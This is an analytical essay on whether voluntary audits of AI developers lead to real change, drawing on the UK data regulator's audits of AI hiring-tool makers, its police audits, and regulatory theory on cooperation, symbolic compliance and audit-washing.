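# Do consensual audits of AI developers change practice or just produce agreement?

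## What is a consensual audit, and what would count as a change in practice?

A consensual audit is one that an organisation agrees to and could have refused. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator carries out these audits under a 2018 law. It has used them to audit police forces and other public bodies and, from August 2023, companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) tools for recruitment. The regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until September 2026, when it became the Information Commission.

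The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that its auditors made 296 recommendations and the companies rejected none. The ICO (2024) announced the outcome under a headline about "better data protection for job seekers", and the trade site Tech Monitor wrote that companies had accepted the recommendations and changed their tools as a result. They may have, but companies can agree with a regulator for many reasons, and the number of accepted recommendations would be the same whether or not they then changed their tools.

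The question is pressing for frontier AI companies, which build models at or near the highest level of capability, because most outside access to those models depends on the companies' consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that participation was voluntary and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, also under a voluntary accord, with the White House.

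### What an auditor does

People who work on AI use the word "audit" loosely. Bogen (2025) complained in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" are sometimes synonyms and sometimes names for dramatically different activities. The danger is that lawmakers can require an "audit", get a checkbox exercise, and believe they have made something safer.

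Brundage and colleagues define an audit more strictly. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. A third-party evaluation, in which a body outside the company tests an AI model, is narrower. For example, an evaluator might measure how much help a model gives with a cyberattack, while an auditor might also ask who in the company read the result and whether that person had the power to delay the release.

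The ICO's procedure is fairly typical of how an audit runs. According to its guidance for organisations, the audit is free, and the two sides first agree a scope and record it in a letter of engagement. The auditors read policies, interview key staff, review management data and watch the procedures in practice, spending no more than three days on site. They aim to finish a report with findings and recommendations within 30 working days of the site visit. They return for a follow-up review about six months after the audit.

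The company responds to the report before the auditors follow up. In its audits of police forces and criminal justice agencies, the ICO (2023) required each body to accept, partially accept or reject every recommendation, and to write an action plan stating how and when the work would be done and who would do it. So the audited body has a say in what the auditors examine, and it alone decides which recommendations to accept.

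### Who can refuse

UK law defines consensual and compulsory audits in separate sections of the same statute. Under section 129, headed *Consensual audits* (2018), the regulator may assess "with the consent of" an organisation whether it follows good practice, and must tell it the results. The section contains no duty to act on them.

Under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018), the regulator can audit an organisation without its consent by serving an "assessment notice", which obliges the organisation to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and allow them to watch it handle personal data. The organisation can appeal. Since February 2026, a notice can also oblige it to commission and pay for a report from an approved person. This power complicates the word "consensual" a little, because a company that turns down an ICO audit knows that the regulator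 can compel one. Private evaluators usually have no such power.

Companies also commission audits themselves, choosing the auditor, agreeing the terms and paying the bill. These audits are consensual too, since nobody forces them on the company, but they differ from an ICO audit, in which the regulator sends its own staff at its own expense. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual labels, which hide this difference. A first-party audit is a company's audit of its own products, a second-party audit is one by a customer or other contractual partner, and a third-party audit is one by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. A consultant paid by the company can therefore count as a "third party" without being external in any sense that matters to a sceptic. It is safer to ask who could have refused the audit and who paid for it.

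Some outsiders test AI systems without asking the developer's permission. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a diverse set of faces and compared the error rates by demographic group. They found severe biases, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites their project as an example of outside scrutiny leading to fairer systems. Raji and colleagues note that this sort of work by academics, journalists and non-profit groups is not conventionally considered an audit, though it has exposed some of the worst failures in the field.

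Testers without permission can publish what they like, but they have little inside access. Bogen describes this as a trade between independence and access, but in frontier AI, testers often fall short on both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as something the company invites. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that invited evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered uninvited testers comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged them.

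### From acceptance to lasting change

"The company acted on the audit" can mean at least four things. Suppose auditors recommend that the maker of a tool that scores job applications test it for bias before each release.

| Stage | What it means | The bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The company states that it agrees and will act | The maker replies that it will test every new version |
| Completion | The company has carried out the action, by its own account or on the auditor's check | The maker tests the next version and files the results |
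| Verification | Someone other than the company later checks that the action happened and works | An auditor reruns the test and confirms that it can detect a real gap between groups |
| Lasting change | The practice continues after the auditor has gone, and the harm falls | Two years later the maker still tests each version and fixes what it finds, and comparable men and women get comparable scores |

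A recommendation that a company reports as complete still needs to be verified. Some makers of hiring tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their applications, or even just their names, and the ICO judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. A company could run its bias test on guessed data before every release and report the recommendation as complete, yet learn very little about which groups its tool marks down.

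A high acceptance rate also doesn't show whether audited bodies carried out the recommendations. Across 16 audits of police forces and criminal justice agencies, the ICO made 1,075 recommendations, of which the audited bodies accepted 83% outright and a further 14% in part. The ICO did follow-up audits of fewer than ten of the 16, usually six to twelve months after the original report, and found that 55% of the accepted recommendations it had ranked as most urgent were still unfinished. Some of the delay is understandable, since a force that has never mapped where its personal data goes needs time to do so.

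A written policy is weak evidence of what a company does. One company in the recruitment audits kept a large database of potential candidates and told the public that it retained each profile for a year. Its system restarted that year whenever new information arrived, and the ICO found that the company was keeping most of the database indefinitely. An auditor who had asked only for a retention policy would have missed this. When a company satisfies its auditor with such documents but doesn't change its practice, that is ritual compliance, and a count of completed actions cannot distinguish it from a real change.

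### Why the effect is hard to measure

A company that improves after an audit might have improved anyway, and companies that volunteer for audits are the kind that probably would have. The ICO describes its audits as most suited to larger organisations that understand the basics of the law and already have some policies in place.

Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Say that 80% of audited companies test their tools for bias a year after the audit, against 40% of companies that had no audit. The gap is 40 percentage points. Now say that 70% of the audited companies would have been testing by then without any auditor. The sum becomes:

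(80 − 40) = (80 − 70) + (70 − 40)

The audit added 10 points. The other 30 are a selection effect, reflecting the kind of company that volunteers. However, nobody can observe the figure of 70, which is the result without an audit for companies that had one, because no company is both audited and unaudited in the same year.

Comparing volunteers with companies that were compelled to have an audit does not solve this. According to the ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, a compulsory audit starts with a referral and a decision on whether to proceed with a notice or do something else, so the organisations are not chosen at random. If the regulator reserves its notices for organisations it is already worried about, they will probably look worse than the volunteers afterwards, however good the audit was. They may also improve more, because they had more to put right.

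Timing also makes it hard to tell why a single company changed its practice. The recruitment audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024, and in March 2024 the UK government published its own guide to responsible AI in recruitment, which the ICO cites. A toolmaker that began testing for bias in April 2024 might have been responding to its auditor, to the guide, or to a customer who had read the guide. Someone who only compared the company's practice before and after the audit would credit the auditor in all three cases.

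Who reports the changes also matters. In the police follow-ups, the ICO asked each body to mark its own actions as complete, in progress or not started. It requested documentary evidence for the urgent and high-priority recommendations, which made up about seven in ten of the total, and only commentary for the rest. This is better than taking everything on trust, but the evidence still came from the audited body.

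Broad categories can make such reports sound stronger than they are. In its review of the audit year 2022/23, the ICO stated that organisations had carried out or begun work on 96% of the recommendations they had accepted by the time it followed up, and it took this as proof of "real measurable change". This counts an urgent recommendation as a success even if a police force had only started work on it. The same review reports that over 73% of respondents credited the audit with a better data protection culture. They may well be right, but they had to estimate what would have happened without the audit, which they could not observe any better than anyone else.

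A convincing study would deal with these problems in its design, most cleanly by assigning audits at random. A regulator could take 60 makers of hiring tools that had all agreed to an audit, randomly choose 30 to audit this year, and leave the other 30 until later. Since all 60 volunteered, willingness could not explain a difference between the groups, and new laws or guides would apply to both. Researchers would then measure an outcome that the companies do not report, for instance by sending every tool the same made-up applications and comparing the scores for men and women. They would repeat the test a year or two after the auditors had left. The results would hold only for companies willing to volunteer, but those are the only companies that consensual audits cover.

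When researchers cannot assign audits at random, the next best design compares audited companies with others on an outcome that outsiders measure. AI has at least one such comparison, though the companies had not consented to the audits. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that companies whose face-analysis systems outsiders had already publicly audited showed smaller disparities between demographic groups than other companies did. Because those companies were not chosen at random, some of the difference may have other causes. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly tested them, and *Saving Face* raises the possibility that audits push companies to improve only on the tasks they test. A good study would therefore also measure something the auditor had not examined.

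None of this transfers easily to frontier AI. With half a dozen companies, assigning audits by lottery would put three in each group, and one unusual company could decide the result. Evidence about these companies has to come from tracking what each one did after individual findings, and from industries with enough firms to run the experiment properly.

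## Why might a company that agrees with its auditor change, and why might it not?

Scholars were arguing about whether businesses respond to persuasion long before anyone audited an AI system. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite found that most regulators favored persuasion while most academics favored penalties. They thought both were half right. They drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, where he had interviewed executives and watched them deal with inspectors.

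### Why cooperation can work

Ayres and Braithwaite start from the premise that managers have mixed motives. The same nursing home director may want to make money, obey the law and look after her residents, and which motive wins can change from month to month. If an inspector opens with a fine, a director who took pride in her work feels insulted and stops looking for faults herself. Businesses start to share ways of fighting inspectors, and the inspectors spend their budget on court cases. But a company that cares only about money can easily exploit an inspector who only ever persuades.

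Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory that the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, punishes it when it does, and forgives it once it complies. A company that cheats gains once and then faces a hostile regulator, so it does better to comply if it expects many more dealings. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that a company motivated only by profit would always cheat in a single encounter.

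The regulator's responses form a pyramid of increasing severity. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator tries persuasion. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent loss. A regulator needs the middle steps because nobody believes a threat that is too drastic to carry out. For example, a regulator that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air will almost never do so.

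Ayres and Braithwaite defend persuasion with penalties available if it fails, and many consensual audits have no such penalties. They cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat. Bowles based this on his impressions and did not measure it. If he was roughly right, though, an auditor without penalties can count on only about one company in five to comply.

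More encouragingly, Braithwaite observed that profit-making nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where inspectors never took legal action. When he asked why, managers told him that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. He did not estimate how common each motive was. His fieldwork is good evidence that companies sometimes change without a threat, but it doesn't show whether most do.

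Persuasion is also the obvious remedy when a company did not know it was doing anything wrong. One nursing home proprietor welcomed the inspectors, admitting that after so many years the staff probably no longer noticed problems. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) describes an approach to enforcement in which the regulator responds to an organisation's reasons for not complying, and ignorance calls for an explanation more than a fine. Some of the recruitment toolmakers that guessed candidates' ethnicity from their names may have thought the guesses were good enough for monitoring bias. A company in that position has good reason to act on what its auditor tells it, but it has less reason if the fault was saving it money.

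A friendly auditor also learns more than a hostile one. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones gathered the information that later let them be tough. In almost every nursing home inspection in the United States and Australia, a staff member gave the inspectors a useful tip. Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office thought a safety measure too expensive, and point to the files that documented the problem. An adversarial auditor at an AI company might never hear about such files. However, people inform partly because they fear punishment themselves, so they have less reason to inform an auditor who can't punish anyone.

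Those safety directors wanted the inspector to insist on the work because they could not get the money any other way. One nursing home administrator said of inspections, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Perhaps the best reason to expect an audit to change a company that already agrees with it is that the manager who accepts a recommendation may have been asking for the same thing for years. For example, the head of testing at an AI company may have long wanted three more weeks of tests before each release. If an auditor recommends this and the chief executive signs off on it, she can point to that signature the next time a colleague proposes skipping the tests.

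The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker built a theory of corporate self-regulation around the environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance officers who bring public values into a company. *The Open Corporation* (Parker 2002) offered strategies for managers, regulators and outside stakeholders, and *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker 2021) restated the argument. In her theory, a company first commits itself to a new purpose, then acquires the skills it needs, and then builds the purpose into its routines. Parker thinks outsiders have to press the company again at every stage, so on her account agreeing with an auditor is only the commitment, and a company can stall there.

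Her compliance officers will also sometimes find it hard to say no to the business because they work so closely with it. In the *Model Corporate Citizens* chapter of her book, she quotes a compliance manager on the need to be close enough to the business to understand and anticipate what it needs.

### Why agreement can be for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of why a company might not change in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following those structures strictly would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the structures separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying. An AI company could appoint a safety committee in good faith but give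 it no part in setting release dates, so its engineers would go on setting them as before.

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman showed how such structures can mislead the authorities too. American civil rights statutes banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Over time, the employers' own procedures became the standard courts used to judge them. AI auditing is open to the same problem, since an auditor with few official standards to apply may have to measure a company against the company's own safety policy.

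In *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when audits spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced it to political demands. Auditors cannot watch every surgical operation or lesson, so they tend to check an organisation's internal controls, and the organisation learns to produce records that they can check. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure the public whether or not the surgery or teaching improves. His criticism fits some audits better than others. In the recruitment audits, the ICO did check one company's stated retention period against its actual practice.

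Critics of AI audits warn of "audit-washing", a term modelled on greenwashing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that an audit without clear standards gives false assurance and lets a company claim credit for work it has not done. Such an audit can be worse than none, because it reassures customers who would otherwise have asked questions. Raji and colleagues give the example of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Many of the objections to Clearview concerned how it had obtained its photos of faces, which an accuracy test could not address. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, add that industry-led audits and standards lack credibility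 and undermine other efforts.

Parker herself supplied some of the best evidence for the sceptics. From 1991 Australia's competition regulator pressed companies to install internal systems for obeying competition and consumer law. It could not secure compliance through the courts. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and litigated 20 cases. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses and judged that the systems were on the whole "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Companies were most willing to set up complaint-handling procedures. They did less about the other parts, such as holding managers to account and measuring whether the system worked.

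The survey measured systems, not breaches, so a company with a thin system may still have obeyed the law. Enforcement action improved the systems, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect. But the regulator's deputy chair said penalties and court orders had not always changed corporate behaviour for long, which was one reason for promoting the systems.

### How little a yes reveals

A company can agree with its auditor and change little because the auditor has weakened the recommendations. An auditor who wants a good relationship with the company, and who will later announce how many recommendations it accepted, has a reason to recommend what it will accept. Suppose an auditor's draft report recommends that a developer release no new version of its tool until it has passed a bias test. The developer objects that customers are waiting, so the auditor changes the recommendation to "consider bias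 testing in release planning". The developer accepts at once, and the auditor can count the recommendation as accepted even though it no longer requires a test. The auditor has even more reason to weaken recommendations when the company is paying for the audit.

Ayres and Braithwaite warned that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help the company capture the regulator, and they proposed including public interest groups in the negotiations. Those groups are absent when only the auditor and the company settle the wording of a report. Parker reports a harsher criticism from Steve Tombs and David Whyte, who argue that negotiation tends to play down a real conflict between how businesses behave and what regulation in the public interest requires.

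Recommendations can also come to favour paperwork. "Write a testing policy" is easy to draft, accept and check six months later, whereas "find out why the tool marks women down" may take a year and end in a dispute. Ayres and Braithwaite blame punishment, because inspectors who rely on it concentrate on simple, visible breaches and neglect the underlying problems. Power's argument implies that friendly auditors would do much the same, since they too need something they can check. Anyone with enough consensual audit reports could test this by counting how many recommendations are for documents and how many are for changes to the product.

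Agreeing with an auditor usually requires nothing of a company. One inspector told Braithwaite that she and her colleagues deliberately opened by saying that everyone in the room cared about the residents. She knew that some managers cared mainly about profit, but no manager could say so to an inspector. The tactic may well work, because people who say they care about something sometimes act on it. But since managers would agree whether or not they cared, their agreement is very poor evidence of what they will do.

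An invented example shows how poor. Auditors make one demanding recommendation to each of 2,000 companies, and half of the companies will really act on it. Of the 1,000 that will act, 99% accept. Of the 1,000 that will not, 95% accept anyway. The chance that an accepting company will act is therefore:

990 / (990 + 950) ≈ 51%

The chance that the company would act was 50% before anyone replied, so the auditor has learned almost nothing from the acceptance. The auditor would learn much more from a refusal, but refusals are rare. Ten companies that would have acted refuse, along with 50 that would not, so a company that refuses has only a one in six chance of acting.

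Now suppose that the auditor returns to the companies that accepted and checks the practice itself. Of those that acted, 90% pass. Of those that did not, 20% pass anyway, through luck or good presentation. The chance that a company which passes has really acted is:

891 / (891 + 190) ≈ 82%

The gain depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor follows up only by asking for documents, and 80% of the companies that did nothing can supply them, the chance drops back to 54%. Making it harder to accept would also help. Suppose companies had to publish a budget and a deadline in order to accept, and that all the companies that meant to act were still willing to, but only 40% of the others were.

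| What the auditor knows | Companies that act | Companies that do not | Chance of real action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The company accepted | 990 | 950 | 51% |
| It accepted and later supplied documents | 891 | 760 | 54% |
| It accepted with a published budget and deadline | 990 | 400 | 71% |
| It accepted and later passed a check of the practice | 891 | 190 | 82% |

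Many companies that agree with their auditor intend to change but then run out of time or money. This makes their initial agreement less informative, because even they may not yet know whether they will change.

### Where the two views part

Supporters and sceptics of cooperative audits both expect companies to accept most recommendations, so a better test is whether companies complete expensive recommendations as often as cheap ones. If the sceptics are right, companies will complete cheap, visible actions, such as posting a policy on their website, but not expensive ones, such as hiring testers. If cooperation works as its supporters hope, companies will complete the expensive ones too, though perhaps more slowly.

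Money complicates this test, because even a sincere manager will leave costly work undone when the budget runs out. One of Braithwaite's interviewees advised the directors of nursing in his homes to sort their tasks under "Must do. Should do. Could do. Won't do." and to work down the list until the money ran out. The test should therefore compare costly and less costly recommendations that the auditor ranked as equally urgent, at companies that could afford both.

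Another test is whether the company keeps to what it agreed after the auditor leaves. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that managers may put profit first again once the regulator is gone. They expect many managers to keep their word anyway, either because the inspector convinced them or because it will help them in the next negotiation. The second reason disappears if there is no next negotiation. Parker's theory suggests checking whether the audit left someone inside the company with the authority to insist on the change, and what happened when that person changed jobs. The sceptics would expect to find the policy still on file two years later, but nobody running the test it requires.

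Sceptics and believers in cooperation differ most over whether these audits reduce harm. A sceptic can accept that a company completed every agreed action and still expect job applicants to fare no better, whereas a believer in cooperation has to expect some improvement. But a lack of improvement doesn't necessarily support the sceptics, because a company can sincerely carry out a bad recommendation. If the maker of a hiring tool runs its bias test before every release and fixes each gap it finds, but comparable men and women still get different scores, the test was probably poor. The sceptics' view is better supported if the company files the test results and changes nothing.

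## What happened when the UK data regulator audited makers of AI hiring tools?

The recruitment audits of August 2023 to May 2024 are a useful test of whether agreement leads to change, because the companies agreed with nearly everything and the regulator, the ICO, had legal powers it could use if needed. The ICO called the programme "upstream" work, meaning that it went to the companies that build hiring tools before going to the employers that use them.

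Some of the tools searched large databases for people who might suit a vacancy. Others scored CVs or predicted how interested a candidate would be in the job. The rest assessed candidates through games, psychometric tests, written answers or video interviews, and some predicted a candidate's personality type from their language and tone. The ICO left out emotion detection and generative AI, although it knew recruiters were increasingly using generative AI.

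The auditors examined the same ten areas at every company, from security and contracts to bias testing and human review. Besides the usual policies and interviews, they studied design documents and system specifications. The ICO does not list running the tools on test applications among its main methods, so the auditors seem to have judged accuracy and bias largely from the companies' own tests.

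### What the auditors found

Most of the companies were already testing their tools for accuracy before launch and before each update, and most had considered bias. Many used the "four-fifths rule", which requires the selection rate for every group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of white applicants, for example, it must pass at least 40% of black applicants.

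Besides finding guesses about gender and ethnicity too inaccurate, the ICO objected that several companies were creating sensitive data about people who often did not know it. An invented example shows how much the inaccuracy can matter. Say that a tool passes 50% of one ethnic group and 35% of another group of the same size. The ratio is 35/50, or 70%, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Now say that the company guesses ethnicity from names and puts a random one in five people into the wrong group. It will calculate these pass rates:

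First group: (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 35%) = 47%

Second group: (0.8 × 35%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 38%

The ratio is now 38/47, or about 81%, and the same tool passes. Guessing also limited the companies to gender, ethnicity and age, so they could not check whether a tool marked down disabled candidates.

Search functions in some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain characteristics protected by equality law, such as race or sex. The ICO warned that this could lead to discrimination.

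Companies that sold access to candidate databases typically filled them in bulk from job networking sites and social media, or bought the data from vendors. Some had combined information from millions of people's profiles, and candidates and recruiters rarely knew. Several planned to keep the profiles indefinitely. The company whose one-year retention period kept restarting had also failed to check where its vendors got their data. To fix these problems, a company would have to delete old profiles and drop data it cannot trace, not just rewrite its privacy notice, and it would then have less to sell.

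The auditors also found companies misdescribing their legal role. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. Several toolmakers called themselves processors, and some used vague contracts to try to pass all responsibility to the recruiters. But most toolmakers had trained a single model on candidates' data from all their customers, and the ICO considers a company that does this a controller. Such a company must meet a controller's duties, including finding a lawful basis for the training.

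One company had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, on the grounds that it was "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, recruiting managers knew that the grades were indicative, and the tool learned from their corrections. The company's defence therefore depended on how employers used the grades, since the ICO said that better than random would usually not be enough for a tool that made decisions without a human.

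One company showed that better practice was possible. It gave each recruiter a separate version of its tool, trained only on that recruiter's candidates. It asked candidates about no more than ten years of job experience and let them volunteer their demographic details, which it used only to monitor bias.

### What the companies agreed to, and what the ICO checked

The auditors gave the companies 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3%, or about nine, in part, and set actions for every recommendation. It would help to know which nine, since a company that accepts only part of a recommendation has probably worked out what it would cost.

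The companies liked the audits. In feedback to the ICO, they scored them out of ten:

| What the audit helped with | Average score |
|---|---|
| Understanding the main privacy risks in their tool | 9.7 |
| Understanding data protection law | 9.3 |
| Raising awareness of privacy among senior leaders | 9.3 |
| Reducing the privacy risks in their tool | 9.0 |

The score for senior leaders is encouraging, because an audit can strengthen the position of a manager who already wanted the change. But companies might be just as happy with an auditor who asked little of them. One company wrote that the audit had confirmed some of its positions on controllers and processors, a subject on which the ICO had found several companies at fault.

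The ICO's evidence of change is much weaker than its evidence of agreement. After the first round, it followed up with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance. It reviewed their progress and supporting evidence, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. But a company can work towards deleting old profiles for years without finishing. Starting with the worst cases is a sensible use of a small audit team, but the ICO described no similar check on the other companies.

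The ICO made a stronger claim in the press release announcing the report, saying it had followed up with "the organisations" and confirmed that they had implemented the recommended actions. Yet in the same release, one of the audited companies said it was still "actively working to implement" what it had agreed. For example, it was adding information about AI to its privacy policies and "evaluating" its steps to reduce bias. The report's more cautious wording is probably closer to the truth, and it doesn't establish that any single recommendation was fully carried out.

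Outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies changed their practices, because the report identifies them only by labels such as "Organisation A" and the press release refers only to "several" companies. A journalist who wanted to find out whether Organisation A still restarts its retention period would not know which company to contact.

### What follows acceptance in the ICO's other audits

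Organisations almost always accept the ICO's audit recommendations. In the 2022/23 audit year, the ICO completed 71 audits and 25 follow-up reviews, mostly of public bodies, and made over 1,500 recommendations. The audited organisations accepted more than 99% of them in full or in part, so the toolmakers' 100% acceptance rate was not unusual.

The ICO also has an official target for acceptance. Its *Information Commissioner’s Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024/25* (2025) lists a target that organisations accept 90% of audit recommendations in full or in part, and that year they accepted 99%. Such a target gives auditors another reason to weaken their recommendations, though there are some signs that they resist doing so. After the 2022/23 audits, one organisation complained that it had wanted more flexibility over the scope and had found the work demanding, though it also thought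 a few of the recommendations were trivial.

A second target is for organisations to have completed, or be "actioning", 80% of the recommendations they accepted. The result was 96% in 2022/23 and 97% in 2024/25. This measure counts started and finished recommendations equally. The figure would be 96% whether organisations had finished 90 of 100 accepted recommendations and started another six, or finished ten and started 86.

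The audits of police forces and criminal justice agencies give a better idea of what the combined figure includes. At follow-up, 55% of accepted urgent recommendations were unfinished, but all of these were in progress, so they would have met the ICO's target. The ICO (2023) also found that these bodies had completed only 48% of the actions on records management, which covers how an organisation stores, tracks and destroys its files.

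| ICO audits | Recommendations | Accepted in full or part | What the ICO reported at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools, 2023–24 | 296 | 100% | Work "towards implementing" at certain companies |
| All audits, 2022/23 | Over 1,500 | Over 99% | 96% done or in progress |
| Police and criminal justice, 2020–23 | 1,075 | 97% | 55% of accepted urgent recommendations unfinished |

The police figures come from a small sample. The ICO reports nine follow-ups in its introduction but seven later on, perhaps because two took place after the period it gives for the seven, November 2021 to December 2022. It ranked 89 recommendations as urgent across all 16 audits. If these were spread evenly, the follow-ups covered only about 40 to 50 of them, so one slow police force could change the result by several percentage points.

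The follow-ups partly support the sceptics' expectation that organisations would finish the easy paperwork and leave the harder work. Many bodies had not finished mapping what personal data they held, which means going through every department. Some still had too few resources for their data protection officer, the person who oversees compliance. In the 2022/23 review, one organisation told the ICO that it had not managed to set up data protection audits "simply down to lack of funds". Others blamed technology that could not do what the auditors wanted, or the effort of changing habits across a whole organisation. But some police bodies had not finished their policies on data breaches either, and a policy is about the easiest thing an auditor can ask for. The organisations therefore seem more likely to have run short of staff and time than to have been pretending to comply.

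The police audits covered only public bodies, so their figures may not apply to companies. A software company can probably change a product faster than a police force can catalogue decades of paper files, and it does not have to wait for a public budget. But a company that sells a candidate database makes money from keeping data longer than it should, which a police force does not.

The ICO's best evidence of real change in companies comes from its 2022/23 audits of video game makers under a code on children's privacy. It saw evidence that chat, friends lists and similar features were now off by default for British players under 18. It also saw checkpoints in game development where a company could stop a whole project based on the code's criteria alone. Some of these product changes probably cost money. The ICO described them as examples and did not say how many companies had made each one.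 It reported similar success with government bodies whose data sharing it reviewed. Most of them had carried out most of its recommendations before it returned.

### The powers behind the invitation

A company that accepts a recommendation and then ignores it takes some risk. The ICO can carry out compulsory audits and issue enforcement notices, which order an organisation to take or stop an action. It can also impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment*.

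These powers affect what organisations say as well as what they do. The ICO told the police bodies that they were free to reject its lower-priority recommendations, but that a rejection could affect any action the ICO took after a later data breach. An organisation that fears a breach has a reason to accept every recommendation, even if it doesn't expect to have time for the work. The ICO said that failing to finish the urgent work could also count against an organisation, but the organisation can deal with that later.

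In 2024/25, when the toolmakers should have been carrying out what they had accepted, the ICO used its powers sparingly. Its annual report gives these figures for action under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main data protection law:

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 3, totalling £13.1 million | 2, totalling £3.8 million |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 |
| Investigations concluded | 285 | 43 |

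Both of the 2024/25 fines followed data breaches. The Police Service of Northern Ireland had exposed its entire workforce's details in a spreadsheet, and hackers had attacked a software supplier to the health service. Those fines would have given a toolmaker little reason to worry when deciding whether to delete half its database.

The legal scholar David Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, saw "a severe and serious weakening" of regulation and noted that the ICO had issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices that year. HNK Solicitors, a firm that promotes compensation claims over data breaches, summarised his findings and contrasted the two British fines with more than 200 in both Germany and Spain. These counts are a rough guide, since one large fine may deter more companies than many small ones.

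In the annual report that Erdos was criticising, the ICO said it had made "a conscious decision to be selective" and attributed the drop in investigations to a new process for choosing the cases that matter most to the public. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, wrote that "the biggest driver of regulatory compliance is ease of compliance". The ICO is also reluctant to fine public bodies because the money comes out of public services, which is why it cut the Northern Ireland police fine from £5.6 million to £750,000.

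Edwards's view fits companies that break the law because they find it confusing, and some of the toolmakers that called themselves processors may have been among them. It is less convincing for companies whose business depends on breaking the law. If a toolmaker's database is valuable because it holds millions of old profiles, deleting them will reduce its value even if the guidance becomes clearer.

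Enforcement has since recovered. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* counts eight UK GDPR fines in 2025/26, totalling £32.4 million. The regulator fined Reddit £14.47 million over children's data, the largest of the eight, and the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after a cyber-attack. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reported that £18.3 million of the year's fines was still under appeal in July 2026. The prominent cases concerned children's data and security, so they were only an indirect warning to makers of hiring tools.

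### What the ICO found when it turned to employers

The ICO returned to automated hiring in 2025, this time to question employers. *Recruitment rewired* presents the results and stresses that they came from voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". The ICO's *Introduction* to the findings explains that officials contacted 37 employers, some found through case studies on toolmakers' websites. They met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21, but reserved the right to act on serious breaches.

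Most of the employers thought it unlikely that they were letting software make decisions on its own, which would have triggered extra legal safeguards for candidates, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. In the 2024 audits, the ICO had excused the tool that was "at least better than random" partly on the ground that people made the decisions. Its maker's defence looks weaker if employers often misjudge how much they rely on software, though nobody outside the ICO can say whether any of the 16 used that tool.

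The ICO's *Key findings* show little sign that its earlier advice had spread. In 2024 the ICO had told recruiters to get evidence that toolmakers trained and tested their products on representative data. A year or so later, many employers had not fully assessed whether their hiring was fair or biased. Only a few regularly reviewed their results for bias and made sure that the developer had tested for fairness. British law, unlike New York City's, does not require a bias audit. Overall, the ICO concluded, as it had in 2024, that there was more work to do.

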